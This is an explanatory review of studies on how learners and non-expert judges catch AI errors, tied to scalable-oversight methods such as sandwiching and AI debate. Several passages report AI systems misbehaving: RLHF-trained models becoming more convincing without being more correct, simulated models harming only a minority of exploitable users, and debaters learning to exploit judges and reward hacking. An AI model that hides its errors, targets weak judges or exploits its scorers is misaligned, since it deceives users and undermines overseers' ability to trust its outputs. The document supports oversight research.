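Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice scores put an upper limit on how many. Suppose that everyone misled by an error got the problem wrong, and that everyone else did as well as the group without errors. If the participants shown an error scored 30% and the group without errors scored 60%, then half of those shown an error were not misled. If some misled participants got the problem right anyway, fewer than half were not misled.

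Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This saves time for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may have no relevant belief, or a false one that agrees with a wrong answer, like Mei's rule about "to". Other participants were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better. Those who trusted it less reported its errors more often, though they may also have reported more of its correct answers as errors.

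A non-expert should be able to check one statistical fact in a textbook easily. These learners mostly failed before that step, because they didn't realise that the fact needed checking. This is a problem for the view that answers are easier to judge than to produce, and for any assistance that waits for the user to ask for it.

Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell most among women and participants who knew less about the subject beforehand. These differences need confirming because the subgroups were small, with only 177 participants in total, and the study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered participants' belief in their own ability, which could make them more likely to defer next time. They suggest keeping such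 chatbots out of a course until students have learned the basics.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, then tested one version of the chatbot that gave shorter answers and another that always expressed uncertainty. With shorter answers, learners detected more of the errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they didn't consult other resources any more often. A reader can find a fallacy in the answer itself, much as an English speaker can find bad English in a translation, but a false fact looks like any other fact, even in a short answer.

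Learners followed fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A warning attached to every answer doesn't identify the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it should raise c, the general reluctance to accept advice, but barely change d′, the ability to distinguish right advice from wrong, unless it prompts people to check. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need help to stay engaged with the material.

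### Mathematics feedback that was half wrong or all wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), randomly assigned 252 people to four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group got no feedback, and the other three got language-model feedback that contained errors in none, half or all of the cases. To measure learning, the researchers asked the same questions before and after each lesson.

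People who got more wrong feedback rated it as less accurate, so they could detect errors to some extent. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, and knowledge also helped with Spanish in the museum. But prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much people learned from the feedback.

People learned more from feedback that was always wrong than from no feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The feedback may also have helped because it still contained useful steps despite its errors. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, but this doesn't show that it learned less than the group whose feedback was always wrong.

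If the researchers' explanation is right, mistakes do less harm when they are obvious enough to make people distrust the whole source. A person who realizes that one explanation is wrong can distrust the next eleven. The 50% group had to judge each explanation separately, and a learner with a good grammar checker has to find one bad suggestion among many good ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that learners will benefit from a good tutor's occasional errors.

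### Programs that visibly fail

Programming learners can run their code, which gives them a kind of evidence that Mei and Tom lack, but this may not be enough. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who gave a chatbot an error message and got a correct solution that changed the first line of a method, a named block of code. The student copied only the body of the method, so the program still failed. This looked like proof that the chatbot was wrong, and the student repeatedly told it that it had not fixed the error.

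Another student's chatbot failed to solve the problem in several attempts. The researchers warn that a chatbot that keeps failing can convince a beginner that the task itself is flawed. Both students could see that something had gone wrong, but neither could easily tell whether the fault lay with the chatbot, the task or themselves. Similarly, the South Korean pupils often couldn't repair an error even when they saw it underlined.

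Current AI tutors still make many mistakes for learners to catch. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) examined how Google's Gemini tutored children in Scratch, a language in which they build programs from blocks. Of 1,170 classroom responses, 151 correctly identified a mistake, 33 hinted at one, 371 missed one and 48 diagnosed a mistake that didn't exist. The tutor therefore missed about two thirds of the real mistakes and, like Grammarly, missed far more than it invented. In one response, it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not.

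### Sandwiching, and why learner studies resemble it

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The essay is about models that are better than some people at one kind of task. GPT-3, for example, had probably learned enough from medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated the strangers. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people who know less than a model can get it to do its best work.

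Cotra excluded tasks like Go because a Go program can learn from who wins, even if the best players can't recognise its moves as good. Health advice and translation have no such automatic score, so models have to be trained on people's judgements.

One of Cotra's three examples is effectively about language learners. People fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate. Then people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary, try to train it equally well. The other two examples use people who can't code and people who know very little about a subject such as economics or physics.

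Bowman and colleagues, then mostly at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a procedure. Once the non-experts are convinced the model does the task well, the experts compare the result with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because with a sufficiently capable AI system there would be no experts to consult afterwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* measures success by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve.

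The studies of learners fit this design closely.

| Role | Cotra's French example | Spanish health messages | Statistics course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | Someone who barely knows one of the languages | English speakers with little or no Spanish | Learners |
| Work to judge | A model's translations | Spanish translations, some with added errors | The chatbot's answers |
| Expert | People fluent in both languages | Bilingual annotators | The researchers who planted the errors |

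The main part of AI oversight missing from the learners' situation is training the model. Learners decide whether to use a translation, but they don't usually try to improve the translator. Bowman and colleagues also simplified their first experiment by leaving out training. Participants could only chat with a model, and the researchers marked the participants' answers against a key.

One task used specialist exam questions. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition. The researchers left out the best participant on each task because both outperformed the model on their own.

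| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

These results look much better than those from the statistics course, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bowman and colleagues compared people who had a fallible model with people who had no model, and such a model can help people overall even if they miss most of its mistakes. Li and colleagues compared a fallible chatbot with one that made no errors.

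Participants in the Anthropic experiment also questioned the model in ways that learners could copy. They asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation, so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. One participant asked for individual facts first, to avoid getting "primed into believing false answers".

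Still, confidence rose more than accuracy. On the exam questions, the model raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group vote showed near certainty about an exam answer, that answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because the participants knew little about the subject and had limited ways to check.

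People also had plenty of room to improve on the 2022 model. Recchia and colleagues later found that judges given extra assistance did no better overall than judges who just consulted a highly accurate model. Sandwiching experiments also need experts who outperform the model, and these become harder to find as models improve.

### When nobody can mark the answers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for questions that cross several specialities. A heart specialist may not know the right diagnosis but may be able to rule one out. Mei can do the same when she rejects "relevant to move" even if she can't think of "reluctant".

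To see how such judgements could measure a model's accuracy, suppose each question has K possible answers and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, it will have chosen the ruled-out answer once in every K − 1 cases, so:

error rate = (K − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out answer

With four options, if a model chooses the ruled-out answer 5% of the time, we can estimate that it is wrong about 15% of the time without knowing the right answers. But if experts mostly rule out absurd answers, which a good model would never choose, the estimated error rate will be too low.

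The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a harder case in an essay on translation as a safety problem. Suppose there are many texts in English and many in Klingon, but no translations and nobody who speaks both languages. A model trained on all the texts becomes fluent in each language, so in some sense it has the knowledge to translate. The problem is how to train it to translate honestly.

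Asking people to choose the better of two translations doesn't work, since they can't read Klingon. Christiano argues that debate doesn't easily solve the problem either. If one model says that "qapla" means "great success" and another says "minor success", each sentence containing the word provides only a little evidence. To interpret each sentence, the debaters would also have to agree on what its other words mean. They can't settle the disagreement by citing a dictionary entry, as they could in Tom's case.

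Back-translation would be little help if the model always swapped the Klingon words for "friend" and "enemy", because translating back would undo the swap, as can happen with Tom's *halb acht*. A bilingual annotator can discover such a mistake in Spanish, but people using Klingon would have to discover it from its consequences.

Christiano tentatively suggests training a helper to explain Klingon to a person, who then tries to predict the next word of a Klingon text. Good explanations should lead to better predictions. The helper wouldn't have to translate words exactly, and could say that a word seems to mean a small animal like a frog. Christiano calls this a vague hope, since a helper could also improve predictions without explaining the language honestly.

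Klingon is one example of a broader problem in the essay. A model might likewise judge from a mass of experience that a business plan will succeed, without being able to point to any single piece of evidence a person could check. Learner studies can't show how well people would evaluate such a judgment, because they all rely on someone who knows the answer.

### Which way the comparison is biased

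Even where experts exist, a learner's situation differs from that of a person who judges AI output for pay.

| Difference | How it biases the learner evidence |
|---|---|
| Learners who write know what they mean | Too hopeful |
| Learners often work alone, quickly and casually | Too gloomy |
| Learners gradually acquire the missing skill | Too hopeful |
| Training can combine many people's judgements | Too gloomy about scattered mistakes, too hopeful about shared ones |
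| Most learners' tools did not train on those learners' approval | Too hopeful |

Tom knows better than anyone what he wants to tell his landlord, but a judge assessing an answer to someone else's question has no such advantage. Even people judging work they requested may not have it, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* assumes a user who can't fully specify what they want from a piece of software. The bias from this advantage is probably modest, since the Korean students who corrected their own translated essays still left 29% of the mistranslations in place. It disappears when learners read someone else's message, as they did in the museum.

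Paid judges can have instructions, more time and practice over many decisions, which should make them more careful than a pupil short of time in a lesson. However, several of the experiments on learners and translation users already gave people instructions and didn't rush them, and the statistics learners missed most errors despite the bonus.

Even considered judgements are not always stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped some of their preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. People may have little reason to remember which of two similar texts they preferred, so they would not necessarily miss factual errors at the same rate. But the result does suggest that people can rate a text without reading it very carefully.

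Learners also get better at the language. Mei benefits if the help teaches her prepositions, but Cotra wanted methods that would carry over to other subjects and let people supervise work they still couldn't do. The ten-hour training for Chinese students of Spanish is therefore weaker evidence about oversight than the experiments in which people who knew almost no Spanish used back-translations. Judges can also learn from experience if somebody tells them when they were wrong. Bowman and colleagues revealed the right answer after every question, but participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

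A learner needs the particular letter they are writing to be right, whereas a developer can train a model on thousands of judgements, so some of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose each judge sees one right and one wrong answer and picks the right one 62% of the time, the rate implied by the Criterion study's d′ of 0.44. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote quickly becomes reliable as judges are added. But if the wrong answer matches a common false belief, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

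| Chance that each judge is right | One judge | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 89% | over 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 2% |

Poor discrimination is thus less of an obstacle to oversight than to Mei, as long as people make different mistakes. Fluent mistranslations are worrying because they mislead people in the same way. Nearly every English speaker with a year of German would misread *halb acht* as 8.30, so asking a hundred of them wouldn't help. In the Anthropic experiment, voting raised accuracy by nine points on the stories but by only three on the exam questions, perhaps because participants had the same gaps in their knowledge and relied on the same model to fill them.

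### Training on judges' approval

Many older checkers and translation programs learned from existing texts or followed rules that linguists wrote. Chatbot developers add a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from that program. Language learners use these chatbots, but most of the preferences used to train them came from other people.

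If learners were the judges, training would remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they don't. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 50 clumsy errors and 50 fluent ones, and judges reject 80% of the clumsy errors and 20% of the fluent ones. The second row below shows the result if the model learns to correct every rejected error. In the third row, it can't correct the rejected clumsy errors, but learns to make them fluent.

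| | Clumsy errors | Fluent errors | Share of errors that judges accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Model corrects rejected errors | 10 | 40 | 68% |
| Model makes rejected clumsy errors fluent | 10 | 90 | 74% |

Judges accept a larger share of the errors in both the second and third rows. In the second row the model makes half as many errors, while in the third its errors have only become harder to detect, which can happen without any intention to deceive. Measuring only F, the share of wrong answers that people accept, doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to count the model's errors.

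In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported a result like the one in the third row. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks, and people approved wrong answers more often.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and let the model easily earn high scores without doing the task. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. So the direction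 of the bias is fairly clear, but the 2024 experiment is a poor measure of its size.

Average results might also understate the harm to weak judges. In simulations of training on user feedback, models could learn to recognise a small minority of users whose approval they could win by harmful means, and behave badly only towards them. An AI language tutor trained on learners' approval might similarly make fluent errors mainly with beginners, so a teacher who tested it would see nothing wrong.

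Cotra's French example suggests a way to measure the problem. Researchers could train two copies of a translation model, one on the approval of people with a little French and the other on the approval of bilinguals. Other bilinguals would then count the errors in both copies' translations, and people with a little French would try to find them. If the first copy made more errors than the second, and people with a little French caught a smaller share of them, the training would have taught the first copy to exploit the gaps in its judges' French.

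## Whether debate lets non-experts judge well

In two recent experiments, people judged factual claims more accurately after reading a debate between two AI systems than before. People who heard from a single system, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, didn't improve overall. Debate did better than the single adviser mainly because fewer people gave up answers that were already right. Most people who began with a wrong answer kept it, even after a debate.

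### How a debate works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and a debate went like this:

1. Each debater, who has read the story, gets one of the two answers to defend.
2. The judge states how likely each answer seems.
3. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. They can include short quotations, which the software marks as genuine.
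4. The judge reads both statements, comments or asks questions, and updates the probabilities.
5. The debaters reply, and the judge either asks for another round or ends the debate.

If the judge finally gives the right answer a probability p, after asking for t more rounds, the judge's score is:

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the right answer scores about −0.32, one who assigns it 50% scores −1, and one who assigns it 20% scores −2.32. Judges therefore do best by reporting the probability they believe. A judge at 80% should ask for another round only if it seems likely to raise that figure to about 83% or more. Each debater's score depends on the probability the judge assigns to their answer, so each has a reason to attack the other's case.

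Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert defends one answer and the judge can ask questions. They pick the answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy too. Mei is in one when she asks a chatbot why it changed her sentence and the chatbot defends the change.

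Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system rewarded for winning debates should learn to give answers it can defend, and after training it could answer questions without a debate.

### What the judge has to recognise

Debate depends on the assumption that a judge who can't find an error can still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a person choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of the passport or known about the express service, but can understand why each matters.

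Each system picks the reply it rates strongest, so the debate follows a single line of argument until one side has no good answer. It leaves out other things relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the price of flights. A judge can therefore settle a large question by looking at a small part of it, as long as both systems argue well.

The opponent will also raise objections to right answers, because it can't win otherwise. Suppose it always finds the error when there is one. Let v be the share of valid objections that the judge upholds, and u the share of invalid ones. The judge accepts an answer by rejecting the objection to it, so:

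H = 1 − u

F = 1 − v

d′ = z(1 − u) − z(1 − v) = z(v) − z(u)

In a debate, a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones equals their ability to tell valid objections from invalid ones. A judge who upholds 80% of valid objections and 30% of invalid ones has a d′ of about 1.4. A judge who upholds 80% of both has become more suspicious, but has a d′ of zero.

Mathematical analyses of debate usually treat the judge as an algorithm that carries out its checks correctly, but people can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases its guarantees on two rates that must be known for each use: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

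### A debate about half past seven

Suppose Tom is away on Monday, and his flatmate Priya, who knows no German, has to let the technician in. The landlord's letter says "Der Techniker kommt am Montag um halb acht." One model translates the time for her as 8.30, and another as 7.30.

The first model argues that *halb acht* means 8.30, because *halb* is "half", *acht* is "eight", and "half eight" is 8.30 in English. The second replies that German counts the half hour towards the next hour, so *halb acht* is 7.30, and it quotes a dictionary entry for the phrase. The first then objects that the landlord knows his tenants are English and has used the English convention for their benefit.

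| Claim | Can Priya check it? |
|---|---|
| The letter contains *halb acht* | Yes, by looking |
| *Halb* means "half" and *acht* means "eight" | Yes, in a dictionary |
| "Half eight" means 8.30 in British English | Yes, she knows this already |
| *Halb acht* means 7.30 in German | Yes, if a dictionary lists the whole phrase |
| The landlord uses the English convention when he writes to English tenants | No |

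The first three claims are all true, but they support the wrong answer. Priya could have checked each of them and still expected the technician at 8.30. She would have had no reason to look up the whole phrase until she read the second model's claim that it didn't mean what its parts suggest. Debate should handle this kind of error well, because it is hard to notice but easy to confirm once someone points it out.

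She has to trust the claim about the landlord or judge whether it is plausible. It isn't very plausible, since he wrote the letter in German, but a judge who believed it would choose the wrong time despite having the dictionary entry. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI research. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones can leave some that still need judgement, such as how much an experiment matters, and experts may disagree about them. It is still unknown whether these smaller questions are easier to judge correctly than the original one.

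Priya also relies on the models for everything they don't dispute, such as the meaning of *Montag*. This is reasonable if each model would point out a false claim whenever that helped it win. But if both are copies of the same system, they may make the same mistake, and then neither will point it out.

Without a dictionary, Priya would have only two confident claims about what German speakers mean. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating how a coin landed when nobody can see it. The debaters must be able to show the judge something they couldn't have made up.

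No published experiment appears to have asked learners, or people who don't know the language, to judge a debate about a translation or a grammar correction. In the closest one, by Ki and colleagues, a language model's explanations worked rather like a critic without an opponent. They led people to reject more of both the safe and the unsafe Spanish translations. If a second model had defended the translations, people might have accepted more of the safe ones, but those who knew no Spanish would have needed a way to check which model was right.

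### Early experiments

In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultants caused 52% of the mistakes in consultancy by obscuring the evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well with both methods. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from debates between language models, with people judging up to 88% of similar questions correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with weaker models and extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But when judges could see the same evidence as the debaters,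 they weren't consistently more accurate after a debate than when answering alone.

### Unfamiliar science

Debate judges often already believe one of the answers, as Mei believes her false rule about "to". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on such judges, using 507 responses from native English speakers recruited online.

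The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Then they chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

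Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one specific statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, which left them to test the arguments only against each other and their own knowledge. For example, remembering Concorde would have made the supersonic debate easy.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) after. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, 41 were right before and 39 after. Yet average confidence rose more in the consultancy group (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in the debate group (from 58 to 68).

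Guessing would have given 50%, so the debate group started below chance. Some of its gain may have been a return to chance level, because more people had wrong answers to change than right ones. If all 92 people had been equally likely to switch, the group would have gained about four right answers. It gained 15, so the debates probably did help. The final score of 57.6% is still poor and, by a rough calculation, not significantly better than guessing.

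Among judges who chose the false general statement, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after they read the case for the right answer, so most were still wrong. Among judges who chose the true general statement, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject, which tested whether a debate teaches judges anything they can use elsewhere. The equivalent for Mei would be judging "look forward to hearing" after reading a debate about "used to working". Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, but the final score wasn't significantly above chance.

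When the researchers put judges who had seen the same debate into groups of three and combined their votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Having judges discuss a debate after reading it did not help, as 63% were right before the discussion and 62% after.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a topic where people hold stronger beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Each session had three rounds, in which participants could question one or two copies of GPT-4o that could cite relevant sources.

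| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges finished about 15 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and the difference of about five points between their final scores was not significant. The study's 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so the sessions were not all independent.

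Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy largely because consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded them. When these judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it 39% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptical judges. The sceptics may simply have been less willing to believe an adviser.

### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

The published figures from both experiments show how often judges switched in each direction.

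| Claims, judges and method | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Science, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| COVID-19, mainstream, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| COVID-19, sceptical, debate | 46% | 17% |
| COVID-19, sceptical, consultancy | 49% | 25% |

Debate did better than consultancy because fewer judges gave up right answers, presumably since somebody was there to defend them. It corrected wrong answers no more often. Such a defender could help learners, since the students who used Criterion changed over half of the correct phrases it flagged. If a second system had defended "used to working" when the checker flagged it, Mei might have left it alone.

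The table gives less support to the assumption that people recognise an error once an opponent points it out. In every debate, one side argued for the right answer, yet between 54% and 65% of the judges who began with the wrong answer didn't switch. Some of the debaters may have argued badly, and the judges in the science experiment couldn't look anything up. But Mei also starts out believing her false rule, so one good objection might not change her mind.

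Consultancy is also an unusually harsh comparison, because most tools are right more than half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant who was right a share p of the time, their accuracy would be:

accuracy = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

When p is about 0.70, this equals the 70% that judges reached with debate. With a consultant who was right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79%, but they would reach 90% by accepting every answer. Debate therefore looks most useful when people have a particular reason to doubt an answer, or when a system may be trying to mislead them. Tom probably doesn't need a debate for every sentence his translator produces.

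Evidence is mixed on whether judges' confidence shows which of them to trust. In the science experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of judges were that confident. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that neither judges' confidence nor their self-reported expertise predicted their accuracy.

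### Weaker AI systems as judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train models on the verdicts of other models. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the same as guessing.

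The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training, so a debate could add little. People began at 41% and had much more room to improve. The smallest models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Carro and colleagues offer these explanations tentatively, because they didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then improved by 10 and 7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve, and when it had the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. This drop is hard to interpret. The model may just have been following the instruction to hold that belief, but it was also told to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

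In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate could make AI judges' verdicts more useful as training rewards. One model wrote a program or answered a logic puzzle, and another criticised or endorsed the answer. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. Neither the debaters nor the single adviser in the comparison group had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, which makes this a fairer test than most.

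The researchers tried five combinations of debaters and judge. In three of them, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In these three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, approving a wrong answer would reward a mistake. A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of debate made no measurable difference.

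Debate had no effect in the other two combinations. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In one combination, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It mostly summarised what the critic said instead of testing it. With only five combinations, this explanation for the difference is still a hypothesis.

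Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the rewards but did not train a model on them. Other researchers have begun training models on such rewards, again with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring). In another, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

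The experiments by Elasky and colleagues had no human judges, so they don't show how people would judge the same debates. They also used tasks in which the judge could see all the evidence and work through an example. A person who knows no Spanish can't test an objection to a Spanish sentence that way. Even when people can check, they may not bother, as with the statistics learners who had a textbook but rarely reported their chatbot's errors. An experiment with people would need to record whether they checked the critic's claims and whether they reached the right verdict.
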